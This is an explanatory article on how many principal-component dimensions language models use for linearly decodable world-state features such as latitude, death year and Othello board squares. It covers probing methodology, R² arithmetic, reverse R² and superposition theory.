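# How many dimensions language models use for linear world-state features

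## World state, activations, linear probes and principal components

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. It computes long lists of numbers as it processes the text, and researchers can often use them to recover facts about what the text describes, such as where a city is, when a person died, or which pieces are on a game board. In many cases, a weighted sum of the numbers is enough to recover a fact, which is then called a linear world-state feature. It is harder to determine how much of the model's internal space these features take up. Each list has thousands of numbers, and a fact could occupy a handful of directions in that space or several hundred. Researchers usually investigate this by reducing the lists to the few directions along which they vary most, then checking how well the fact can still be recovered.

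### Activations and world-state features

The models in question are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words, pieces of words or, in a game model, moves) and pass each token through a stack of layers. Each token has its own vector, called the residual stream, which works as a running sum. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes how this sum is built. The stream starts as an embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token. In each layer, the attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens and add their output to the stream, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds its own. In probing, an activation is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer.

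The length of that vector, called the model's width, is a design choice. The model that Nanda and colleagues study, which was trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, has 8 layers and a width of 512. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) probes Llama-2, a family of general-purpose language models, for places and dates. Llama-2's width ranges from 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version to 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Running *n* names through a model and keeping one activation for each gives a table *A* with *n* rows and *d* columns, where *d* is the width.

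A world-state feature is a property of what the text describes, such as a city's latitude, rather than of the wording, such as whether a word is a noun. Latitude is a convenient example because it is a single number between −90 and 90 degrees. Longitude is more awkward because it forms a loop around the Earth, as *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) points out. Two places at 179° east and 179° west are neighbours, but their longitudes, written as 179 and −179, differ by 358. The year a historical figure died is also a single number, and it ranges from 1000 BC to AD 2000 in Gurnee and Tegmark's set of 37,539 names.

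The content of a square on an Othello board is a different kind of feature because it can change many times within one game. Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 grid in which a move can flip the opponent's discs. Nanda and colleagues label each square as mine, yours or empty, from the perspective of the player whose turn it is. The input contains only the moves, so determining a square's label requires the whole history of the game up to that point. A city's latitude, by contrast, is the same in every text, and a model can only have learned it in training.

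### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small regression or classification model that takes activations as its input and predicts the feature. For a number such as latitude, the prediction is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with one weight per entry. Those weights themselves form a vector of length *d*, so a probe amounts to a direction in activation space, and its prediction depends only on how far an activation extends along that direction. Gurnee and Tegmark fit their probes by ridge regression:

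$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

Here *Y* holds the true values, in one column for a year or two for latitude and longitude. The first term is the squared error of the predictions, and the second is a penalty on large weights, scaled by λ. A λ of zero gives ordinary least squares, and a large λ shrinks all the weights towards zero. Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation on the training data, which means predicting each item from a fit to all the others and choosing the λ with the smallest total error.

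For a categorical feature, the probe computes one weighted sum per label and converts the sums into probabilities. The probe for a single Othello square is therefore a 512 × 3 matrix.

Researchers keep the probe linear so that it adds little computation of its own. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) warns that a decoder able to gather cues over several steps and apply the update rule itself may reconstruct a world state that the model never computed. A linear probe is much less able to do this. Its success still shows only that the information can be read from the activations, and Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model does not necessarily use what a probe can find.

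### Scoring a probe

Probes need testing on items that played no part in fitting them. The usual score for a numerical feature is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the probe's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from always guessing the mean. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, treat held-out R² as a comparison between a predictor that uses the inputs and one that ignores them. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than the mean. R² lies between 0 and 1 on training data, but it has no lower limit on new data because a bad probe can do far worse than the mean.

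Tipton (2026) stresses in *Designing for Prediction* that held-out R² measures how much of a relationship a particular study recovers. It therefore depends on the number of items and predictors as well as the strength of the relationship, and R² values from datasets of very different sizes are not directly comparable.

Spearman correlation, unlike R², measures only how well the predictions match the order of the true values. It replaces both sets of values by their ranks and takes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Suppose five cities lie at latitudes 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and a probe predicts 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34. The Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is right, but R² is only 0.36 because the spread is much too narrow. If the probe instead placed every city 20 degrees too far north, the Spearman correlation would still be 1 and R² would fall to −1. A probe with a high Spearman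 correlation and a low R² therefore gets the order right but the scale or offset wrong.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) re-describes a table of activations in terms of new directions. The first is the direction along which the activations vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on until all *d* dimensions are used up. In one line:

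$$z_j = A c_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(z_j) = v_j, \qquad v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \dots \ge v_d$$

*A* is the table with each column's mean subtracted. The vector $c_j$ is the *j*-th eigenvector of the covariance matrix of *A*, scaled to length 1, and $z_j$ holds every item's score on component *j*. Scores on different components are uncorrelated. The first *k* components account for a share $(v_1 + \dots + v_k)/(v_1 + \dots + v_d)$ of the total variance.

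PCA uses only the activations, not world-state values such as latitudes or death years. It orders components by how much the activations vary along them, whatever the reason for that variation. The components also depend on the items in the table, so the same model's leading components may be quite different for a list of cities and a list of songs.

### The top-k procedure

A top-*k* probe is a linear probe that takes the first *k* principal components of the activation as input instead of the full activation.

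1. Choose a token and a layer, and collect the activations. The usual token is the last one of the name or prompt, because the stream there can draw on everything before it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, follow this convention in a comparison of probing methods on 113 datasets.
2. Split the items into a training set and a held-out set, with closely related items on the same side. Gurnee and Tegmark keep all works by one creator together, for instance, and all the buildings of one New York complex.
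3. Using the training rows only, compute the mean activation, subtract it, and find the principal components.
4. Keep the first *k* components, so that each item now has *k* numbers where it had *d*.
5. Fit the probe to the training items, and settle any ridge penalty by cross-validation within them.
6. Apply the same mean, components and weights to the held-out items, and compute R² and Spearman correlation.
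7. Repeat for a range of *k*, and compare the resulting curve with the score of a probe on the full activation.

The third step is easy to get wrong, because fitting PCA on all the data can bias the test score even though PCA doesn't use the target. A standard statistical learning textbook says that screening features without using the labels can be done before holding items out, but *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows that this advice can fail. Held-out items that helped determine the transformation no longer behave like new items, and the resulting bias can go in either direction. The paper's own examples are variance-based selection, rescaling and grouping rare categories. For PCA, it cites earlier work on gene-expression data where the scores were too optimistic. The bias is easy to avoid by learning every transformation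 from the training rows only and then applying it to the rest. The documentation for the Python library scikit-learn gives the same rule in *Common pitfalls* and lists PCA among the steps that can leak information from the held-out data.

Kantamneni and colleagues tune *k* on validation data in a baseline they call PCA regression. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) mostly fixes *k* at 64 to reduce noise and make probes easier to compare. The whole curve of held-out score against *k* is the informative result for measuring how many dimensions a feature uses. If a researcher reports only the *k* with the best held-out score, choosing *k* on the held-out items inflates that score.

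A latitude probe on the top 20 principal components still defines a single direction, because it combines the 20 component scores into one number. Yao and colleagues translate such probes' weights back into directions in the full space to compare probes from different datasets. The 20 is the number of dimensions in the subspace that contains the probe's direction.

The main reason to project activations onto their leading components before fitting a probe is to reduce the risk of memorisation. A full probe on Llama-2 has between 4,096 and 8,192 weights for each target, which Gurnee and Tegmark note is enough for "substantial memorization" of the training items. The projection cuts the number of weights by two to three orders of magnitude. Tipton's formulas show how much this matters for ordinary least squares, without a ridge penalty. If no item lies far from the others, a fit with *p* predictors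 and *n* items can be expected to beat predicting the mean on held-out data only when the predictors account for more than roughly $(p+1)/n$ of the target's variance. With 10,000 names, that threshold is about 82% for all 8,192 entries of an activation and about 0.2% for 20 components. A ridge penalty reduces the problem considerably, which is why full probes are usable, but success with 20 components gives much less reason to suspect that the result comes from the probe's fitting rather than the model's activations.

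### Four meanings of "concentrated"

Writers on this subject call features concentrated or distributed, and the words can refer to four different properties.

One is concentration in variance. A feature has this property if a top-*k* probe with small *k* does about as well as the full probe, which means the feature lies along directions in which the activations vary strongly.

Another is the existence of a small sufficient subspace, whatever its variance. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, give a formal version, which they apply to grammatical features. Fix a tolerance α, and look for the smallest *d′* such that some projection Π onto *d′* dimensions satisfies

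$$S(\text{best probe on } R) - S(\text{best probe on } \Pi R) \le \alpha$$

where *R* is the full representation and *S* is held-out accuracy. The projection can be any at all, and the search for it uses the labels. The result depends on what sort of probe one allows. With linear probes and a single number as the target, the answer is always 1, because the direction of the full probe is itself a sufficient subspace. The definition becomes informative for features with several parts or categories, or with nonlinear probes, which Hernandez and Andreas use.

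An activation may also encode the same feature redundantly, in more than one set of directions. Researchers test for this by removing the directions that a probe used, fitting a new probe to what remains, and checking whether it can still predict the feature.

Finally, a feature may depend on few neurons or on many. Hernandez and Andreas test this by allowing only projections that pick out individual entries of the vector, so their "neuron" is one coordinate of the representation. Gurnee and Tegmark use the word for a unit inside an MLP block, which reads from the residual stream and writes back to it. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that single coordinates of the stream have some special significance in practice, although the mathematics of the transformer suggests they should have none.

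A small example separates these properties. Let *t* be the feature and *u* some unrelated variation, independent of each other, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and imagine two models whose activations have just two neurons:

Model P: (10*u* + *t*, 10*u* − *t*)

Model Q: (10*t* + *u*, 10*t* − *u*)

In model P, the leading principal component is the sum of the two neurons, which carries 99% of the variance but no information about *t*. A probe on that component therefore has an R² of 0, while a probe on the top two components has an R² of 1. A one-dimensional subspace is enough to recover *t*, because the difference between the neurons is exactly 2*t*. Either neuron alone gives an R² of about 0.01, and removing the difference removes all information about *t*. The feature is thus distributed when measured by variance or by individual neurons, but it fits in one dimension and has no second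 copy.

Model Q swaps *t* and *u*. The top-1 probe is now perfect, and one dimension is again enough. Each neuron alone reaches an R² of 0.99, so a researcher could ablate either one and still read the feature from the other. But removing the sum of the two neurons erases *t* completely, so even in a model this small, whether the feature appears redundant depends on which direction the researcher removes.

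## What the number of components measures: arithmetic and theory

A probe on model P needs both principal components to recover a feature that lies along a single direction. In a real language model, a probe may need dozens of components to recover one direction, because many unrelated components can rank ahead of it. The arithmetic of least squares shows what a count of components measures, and theoretical work on random features and storage capacity limits what we can conclude from that count.

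### R² as a sum over components

Suppose that a researcher has unlimited data, so that sampling error plays no part. Let *y* be the target with its mean subtracted, and let $z_1, \dots, z_k$ be the first *k* component scores, with variances $v_j$. Least squares finds the weights $b_j$ that make the squared error of $\sum_j b_j z_j$ as small as possible. Usually the weight on one predictor depends on which others are in the regression, because predictors overlap. Component scores are uncorrelated, so each weight depends only on its own score:

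$$b_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_j, y)}{v_j}$$

The variance of the prediction is $\sum_j b_j^2 v_j$, with no cross terms. Dividing it by the variance of *y* gives

$$R^2(k) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_j, y)^2}{v_j\,\mathrm{Var}(y)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \rho_j^2$$

where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between score *j* and the target. Each component adds its own squared correlation, whatever came before it. Its variance determines only when it enters the sum.

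If a feature is exactly the score on the 13th component, R² is 0 at *k* = 12 and 1 at *k* = 13. The feature needs 13 components in this sense, but it is still one direction. Any linear readout of a single number also uses one direction, so *k* measures how many components a researcher has to keep, in order of variance, to capture enough of that direction.

Kernel theorists, who study regression on very large sets of features, plot almost the same curve. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) defines a target's cumulative power as the proportion of the target that lies in a kernel's first *k* modes. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) interprets this as the fraction of the target's variance that the first *k* features explain. For linear regression on activations, the modes are the principal components, and the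 cumulative power is R²(*k*) divided by its final value. The 2020 paper proves that if one target's curve lies above another's at every *k*, regression has a lower relative error on the first target at every training set size. Features in the leading components are therefore easier to learn from few examples, even for a probe trained on the whole activation.

With *n* training items, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight on component *j* by $n v_j/(n v_j + \lambda)$, where $v_j$ is the component's variance and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. This factor is close to 1 for high-variance components and close to 0 for low-variance ones. A ridge probe therefore shrinks the weights on the low-variance components that a top-*k* probe removes entirely.

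### A worked example

Take an activation with three components and a target with variance 1.

| Component | Score variance | Share of variance | Correlation with target | Top-*k* R² | Least-squares weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 77.5% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 25 | 19.4% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.1% | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.45 |

The first two components account for 97% of the variance, so the effective dimension at the 95% threshold is 2. A probe on those two components recovers 5% of the target. The best single direction, whose weights are in the last column, reaches an R² of 0.86 and depends almost entirely on a component that a researcher might discard as noise.

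Partial least squares (PLS) uses the target to choose its directions, but it looks for covariance, which is correlation multiplied by spread. Its first direction has weights proportional to $\rho_j\sqrt{v_j}$, here 1, 1 and 1.8. The R² of that direction is

$$\frac{(1 + 1 + 3.24)^2}{100 \cdot 1 + 25 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 3.24} = \frac{27.46}{137.96} \approx 0.20$$

The third component has the largest weight, but the first varies so much more that it still dominates the sum. A second PLS component raises R² to 0.58, and a third raises it to 0.86. A single direction can recover the target as well as possible, but neither PCA nor PLS finds it in one step.

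The same arithmetic affects a popular probe for yes-or-no features, whose direction is the difference between the mean activations of the two classes. That difference is proportional to the covariance between the activations and the label, so it is the first PLS direction. Yao and colleagues found that cutting activations to 64 components made no meaningful difference to such a probe's performance on rhetorical questions, and they attribute this to how little variance the later components hold. But a difference-of-means probe gives low-variance components little influence, so this test could easily miss a signal there. They also report that the cut did not materially affect logistic and hinge classifiers, which is better evidence because those probes can put large weights on low-variance components.

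### What moves a feature up or down the order

Adding songs to a list of cities creates a high-variance direction that separates the two groups' means, which can push the component that carries latitude further down the variance ranking. A table with *g* groups can have up to *g* − 1 such directions. Countries may act as groups in data on places, and centuries in data on dates.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows how much the data can affect a direction's share of the variance. On eight task datasets at one layer, a truth direction, which a linear probe uses to separate true from false inputs, holds between 0.49% and 29.30% of the variance. In the lowest case, a direction at right angles to it holds 28.17%. In the highest case, the truth direction holds more variance than any direction at right angles to it.

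The choice of tokens can matter even more. In the middle layers of many models, the activation of the first token in a text becomes enormous. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that the leading direction then holds at least *M*/(*M* + *R*) of the total squared length, where *M* is the squared length of the first token's activation and *R* is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others in the text. They found that the first token's activation grows in length by factors of 1,000 to 10,000 in six models. If it is 1,000 times as long as each of 99 others, the leading direction holds at least 99.99% of the total. The theorem concerns activations without the mean subtracted, but subtracting the mean in this example shortens the first token's activation by only about a hundredth.

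To check the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP layer's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The length of that token's vector then stayed within a factor of two of the others. An entropy measure that approaches zero when one direction dominates stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to its usual 0.02. The usual probing procedure excludes this outlier by keeping only the last token of each name, but averaging over all the tokens in a text would include it.

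Some individual coordinates are also very large at ordinary tokens. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found a handful of coordinates 10 to 100 times the median in every transformer it examined. A coordinate with the same huge value for every item has no effect once the mean is subtracted, but one that varies can account for most of the variance. In an activation with 4,096 entries, a single coordinate with 100 times the standard deviation of each of the others would account for 71% of the variance.

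Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for grammatical features such as tense and number. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few components are enough to explain 90% or even 95% of the variance. This collapse coincides with extreme activations. The largest in Qwen2.5-1.5B are around 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, whose effective dimension declines smoothly. Probe accuracy for these features still stays near 0.9 or above through most layers of the English models. A low effective dimension can therefore reflect a few extreme coordinates, and does not show that a probe would work with so few components.

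One remedy is to standardise the data, as *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) describes, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation so that no coordinate dominates. Rescaling leaves the R² of a full least-squares probe unchanged, because different weights can compensate, but it changes the principal components and therefore *k*. In the worked example, scaling all three scores to variance 1 makes the PCA order arbitrary, and the first PLS component then reaches 0.86 on its own. *All Bark and No Bite* also discusses a harsher method that deletes the top *d*/100 components. With 4,096 dimensions, this deletes about 41 components and would remove any feature that a top-20 probe could read.

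Sample size also changes *k*. The population curve never falls, but in ordinary least squares an extra component improves the held-out score only if its squared correlation exceeds roughly $(1 - R^2)/n$. If half of the target's variance remains unexplained, that threshold is 0.0005 with 1,000 items and 0.00005 with 10,000. A hundred components, each with a squared correlation of 0.0004, would add 0.04 to the population R². They would not improve the held-out score with 1,000 items, but would add most of that 0.04 with 10,000. A feature spread thinly over many components can therefore look more concentrated in a small dataset than it is.

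These effects make it hard to infer the geometry from a score. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar and Feather, 2023) splits regression error into the effects of the variance spectrum, the alignment of its directions with the target, and the size of the training set. In its analysis of vision networks that predict activity in the visual cortex, several different geometries give similarly low errors.

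### High variance does not mean high importance

A component that explains little variance can matter as much to the model as a leading one. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. The network classified held-out items perfectly on both features, and it used the same layer in the same way for both. But the linear feature explained over 50% of that layer's variance, and the nonlinear one only about 5%.

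The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more variance. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not disappear. Lampinen and colleagues also trace part of the gap to the number of ways a network can compute a nonlinear feature, which spreads the variance over more dimensions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows that the problem grows with more features. The easy features always occupied at least the first two components. With four easy features, the hard feature's clusters were difficult to see. The value of that feature depended on whether a sum was odd or even.

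Language models also have such low-variance features. *Fresh in memory* (2025) studies a model trained on one dataset and then on another. A linear probe can tell from the activations which dataset an item came from, but the two groups overlap completely on the first two principal components, so a plot of those components would have missed a feature that a probe can read. The first component holds less than 7% of the variance, the second less than 6%, and the first ten together less than 30%, so the overlap does not show how far down the order of components the signal lies.

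### Linear readouts from random features

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues that a linear probe can succeed even on a network with random weights, so a successful probe may not have found something the model learned. The arithmetic so far depends on the assumption that it has.

Their argument builds on older results about random features. Suppose that a property of the input, such as an object's position in an image, is a reasonably smooth function of that input. It is then possible to write it as a weighted average over infinitely many random functions. Keeping only *d* of those functions gives an approximation with an expected squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*d*. The approximation is a weighted sum of *d* random features, which is just what a linear probe computes. For *r* properties, the number of features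 that guarantees a squared error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ is

$$d \ge \frac{r K^2 B^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

where *K* bounds the size of the random functions and *B* measures how complicated the properties are. A sufficiently wide random network would therefore pass a probing test without having learned anything about the properties.

How much this threatens a probing result depends on the feature. The contents of an Othello square are a function of the moves in the input, so a probe on a wide random network could in principle recover some of them, although the function is far from smooth. But apart from regional patterns in spelling, the letters of a city's name carry very little information about its latitude, so a probe on random features should do badly on held-out cities.

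Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this case with what they call a linear world model. Let *z* be the world variables, rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1. A network *f* is a linear world model of *z* if

$$f(x) = Wz(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2 \le \sigma^2 \|W\|_F^2$$

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with *z* and σ² is small. The activations are then a flat image of the world variables plus a little extra. This is a much stronger condition than linear readability, because the variables have to account for most of the activation's variance.

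### Reverse R², its ceiling and spectral concentration

The direct way to test this condition is to run the regression backwards. Reverse R² is the share of activation variance that a linear map from the world variables to the activations explains:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|f(x) - W_{\mathrm{rev}}z(x) - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\|^2}$$

Forward and reverse R² can differ greatly. If an activation consists of two world variables and 998 unrelated ones, all with variance 1, a forward probe recovers both world variables perfectly, but reverse R² is 0.002. For a single target, reverse R² is the sum of $v_j\rho_j^2$ divided by the sum of $v_j$, while forward R² is the unweighted sum of the same squared correlations. In the worked example, forward R² is 0.86 and reverse R² is 5.24/129, or about 0.04.

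Reverse R² can be low because there are few world variables, whichever ones are chosen. A linear map from *r* variables can produce at most *r* dimensions, so it cannot explain a larger share of the variance than the top *r* components do. Kutluozen and colleagues use that share as a ceiling and report reverse R² as a fraction of it. In the worked example, the ceiling is 0.775 and the target's reverse R² is about 5% of it.

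Their other spectral test measures whether the leading components follow the world variables, regardless of how much variance each component has. It keeps the top *m* components, rescales each to variance 1, and computes reverse R² again. The value at *m* = *r*, called the spectral concentration, is closely related to the top-*k* curve. For uncorrelated world variables, reverse R² on *m* rescaled components equals *r*/*m* times the average R² of top-*m* probes on those variables, so the spectral concentration is the average R² of the top-*r* probes. In the worked example *r* is 1, so the spectral concentration is 0.01, the R² of the first component.

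Low values on these tests rule out a linear world model of the chosen variables, but the tests cannot prove that one exists. A variable also scores low if the network encodes it faithfully but along a curve, as it might encode longitude.

### A simulation and some vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on a small simulated problem with a known answer. They drew points from a square, passed the two coordinates through 256 random cosine functions, and fed the results to two-layer networks. They left some networks at their random initial weights and trained the others to output the coordinates through a linear readout, with or without weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights.

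By a width of about 100, forward R² was close to 1 even for the random networks, but their reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. At a width of 1,024, both kinds of trained network had a forward R² of 1.000, but reverse R² was 0.9935 with weight decay and 0.7841 without it. The top two components accounted for 99.57% of the variance in the network with weight decay, compared with about 25% in a random network.

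The least-squares weights suggest why the penalty has this effect. The readout needs a large weight to read a feature from a low-variance direction, like the 0.45 on the third component in the worked example. Penalising large weights therefore pushes the network to move the feature into a high-variance direction. A language model has no readout that must report latitude, so its training may not create a similar pressure.

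Spectral concentration separated the networks less cleanly. It rose with width in the random networks and reached 0.71 at a width of 1,024. Given the link with top-*k* probes, two components of a random network at that width recovered about 71% of the coordinates' variance. A small *k* therefore does not prove learning in a problem this simple, where only two numbers generate all the inputs.

The pretrained networks in the study are vision models, not language models. The main one, DINOv3-B/16, converts an image into a vector of 768 numbers. Kutluozen and colleagues gave it cartoon scenes of people and animals and probed for 12 position coordinates. Forward R² was 0.88. Reverse R² was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the same architecture with random weights. In one of the two drawing styles, the pretrained model reached 35% of the ceiling, and the model with random weights reached 5%.

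They describe the alignment with position as concentrated in roughly the top 32 to 64 components. This description needs some care because the plotted curve starts at 32 components and falls for any representation once *m* exceeds *r*. Converting their values into average top-*k* scores gives approximately 0.26 at 12 components, 0.46 at 32, 0.61 at 64 and 0.75 at 256, so much of the positional information lies beyond the first 32 components. They also report that 17 components contain 90% of the variance predictable from the positions, compared with 55 to 59 components in random networks. The 90% refers to activation variance, so a probe on those 17 components could still recover the positions poorly.

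The baselines show that a forward score can mean little in this setting. A linear probe on the raw pixels of the cartoon scenes, shrunk to 32 × 32, reached an R² of 0.995, higher than the pretrained model's. The random network scored 0.33 with a fixed ridge penalty and 0.66 with one chosen by cross-validation, because its features had much less variance and the fixed penalty shrank them more.

Reverse R² is also an unreliable measure of learning. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes on plain backgrounds, the random version of DINOv3 scored 0.61 and the pretrained version 0.09. Position and size account for much of the variation in the pixels of such images, and so also in the activations of a network that stays close to its input. On the cartoon scenes, forward R² rose from 0.855 in the smallest DINOv3 model to 0.914 in the largest, while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Position was easier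 to read from the larger models but accounted for a smaller share of their variance.

Kutluozen and colleagues suggest applying the tests to published probes of language models, including those for board states and for space and time. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) have already run the regression backwards on BERT, an older language model, and on speech models. They point out that probe scores for different features have no common scale. In one speech model, probes identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%, which does not show that speaker identity shapes the activations more. They instead predict the activations from all the features at once, then remove one set and measure how much the error grows. This also separates the effects of features that tend to occur together. In both the text and speech models, grammar and word identity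 each explained some variance that the other did not.

### More features than dimensions

A language model has to keep track of far more features than its activations have dimensions. Superposition is the hypothesis that it does so by giving features directions that are only approximately perpendicular. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) work out how many features this allows.

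In their model, each feature *i* has a value $z_i$ and a representation vector $a_i$, and the activation is the sum of all the $z_i a_i$. Each feature also has a probe vector $b_i$. Applying it to the activation gives

$$\langle b_i, f \rangle = z_i\langle b_i, a_i\rangle + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j \langle b_i, a_j\rangle$$

The first term is the signal, and the second is interference from other features. The readout works if the interference is small, which is possible when few features are active in any one text. If at most *s* are active and every product $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$ is below ε/*s*, the total interference stays below ε.

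Random directions are close enough to perpendicular for linear decoding. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most *s* of *m* features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to $s^2 \log m$ is enough at a fixed error, and that no arrangement can do much better. By their formula, about 6,400 dimensions are enough for a million features with five active and an error below 0.5. Increasing the total to a trillion features raises this to about 12,000, while keeping a million features but doubling the number active to ten raises it to about 26,000. With nonlinear decoding, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to *s* instead of *s*².

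The theory guarantees that every feature is readable, but not that any of them lies in the leading components. If the features are independent and equally common, and their directions are random, the activations vary by about the same amount in every direction, so the order of the PCA components is not meaningful. A top-*k* probe would then recover on average only about *k*/*d* of what the full probe does, or about 0.5% for 20 components out of 4,096.

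Garg and colleagues also construct a more extreme case, in which all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction. They add a large multiple of one shared vector to every $a_i$, and a large multiple of a different shared vector to every $b_i$. If the shared vectors are perpendicular to each other and to all the other vectors, this leaves the readout unchanged and adds only two dimensions. With a multiple of 10 and independent features, the first principal component would hold about 99% of the variance and reflect little more than the total of all the active features. Each feature could still be read from the remaining 1%. Limits on the lengths of the vectors rule out such extreme arrangements, so how close a trained model comes to one has to be measured.

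World-state features fit this theory imperfectly. It assumes that most features are inactive most of the time, but every city has a latitude and every square on a board is either empty or occupied. The choice of data also affects how much each feature contributes to the variance. In a list of only city names, features related to songs or computer code barely vary, so subtracting the mean removes most of their contribution, and features that distinguish cities make up a larger share of the remaining variance. A probe could therefore read latitude from a few leading components of such a list even if the model stores far more features than it has dimensions.

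## Places and dates read from the leading components of pretrained models

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark measured how far down the variance ranking a trained model's world-state features for places and dates lie, which theory alone does not determine. Several later studies have reused their six lists of names.

### Six lists of names

The list of world places comes from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and covers cities, natural features such as lakes, and structures. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, a rough guide to which places a model could be expected to know. Their US list adds counties, postcodes and colleges, and their New York list comes from the city's register of schools, churches, bridges and public housing. For historical figures, they took up to 350 of the best-known people who died in each decade.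 The remaining lists contain songs, films and books released since 1950, and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran every name through three Llama-2 models and six Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and kept the last token's activation at each layer. Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Pythia did much worse than Llama-2, and they suspect this is because it was trained on 300 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion. The table gives held-out R² for Llama-2 at 60% of the model's depth.

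| List | Names | Target | 7B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | Latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York places | 19,838 | Latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Death year | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films, books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
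| Headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe, a small network with 256 hidden neurons, never beats the linear probe by more than 0.02 on any list or Llama-2 model, and it sometimes does worse. The linear probe therefore seems to miss little of the information about places and dates in the activations.

The New York scores are too low to show much about how a model stores locations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the spelling of the names alone gives an R² of 0.33 on that list. The 0.36 from Llama-2-70B falls within the confidence interval of this baseline, and the 0.22 from Llama-2-7B is below it. The results for release dates are much stronger, with the probe for Llama-2-70B recovering 85% to 88% of the possible improvement over the study's baseline.

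### Probes on the largest components

Gurnee and Tegmark then trained top-*k* probes for a range of *k* and compared their scores with those of the full probes. They published the results as curves, without a table of values. Spearman correlation rises much faster with *k* than R² does.

They interpret this gap as evidence that the model represents space and time explicitly. They think the features must account for enough variance to be among the top dozen components, and that the probe needs further components to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees or years. They also noticed that the first several components separate types of entity, such as cities and lakes, which they say is why a probe needs more than a few components.

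The gap between the curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any least-squares probe would produce one. With plenty of data, the correlation between such a probe's predictions and the target is the square root of its R²:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(\hat{y}_k, y) = \sqrt{R^2(k)} = \sqrt{\rho_1^2 + \dots + \rho_k^2}$$

If the predictions and targets are jointly normal, R² values of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50 correspond to Spearman correlations of about 0.30, 0.48 and 0.69. A feature spread thinly over hundreds of components would show the same pattern.

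The gap is unlikely to come from a wrong scale or offset, because least squares fits both at every *k*. Extra components could help if the model's coordinate is a curved function of the real one. One could test for this by checking whether the Spearman correlation exceeds the value that R² implies at each *k*, but Gurnee and Tegmark do not report this comparison. Their nonlinear probes suggest that little curvature remains in the readout from the full activation, although there could be more at small *k*.

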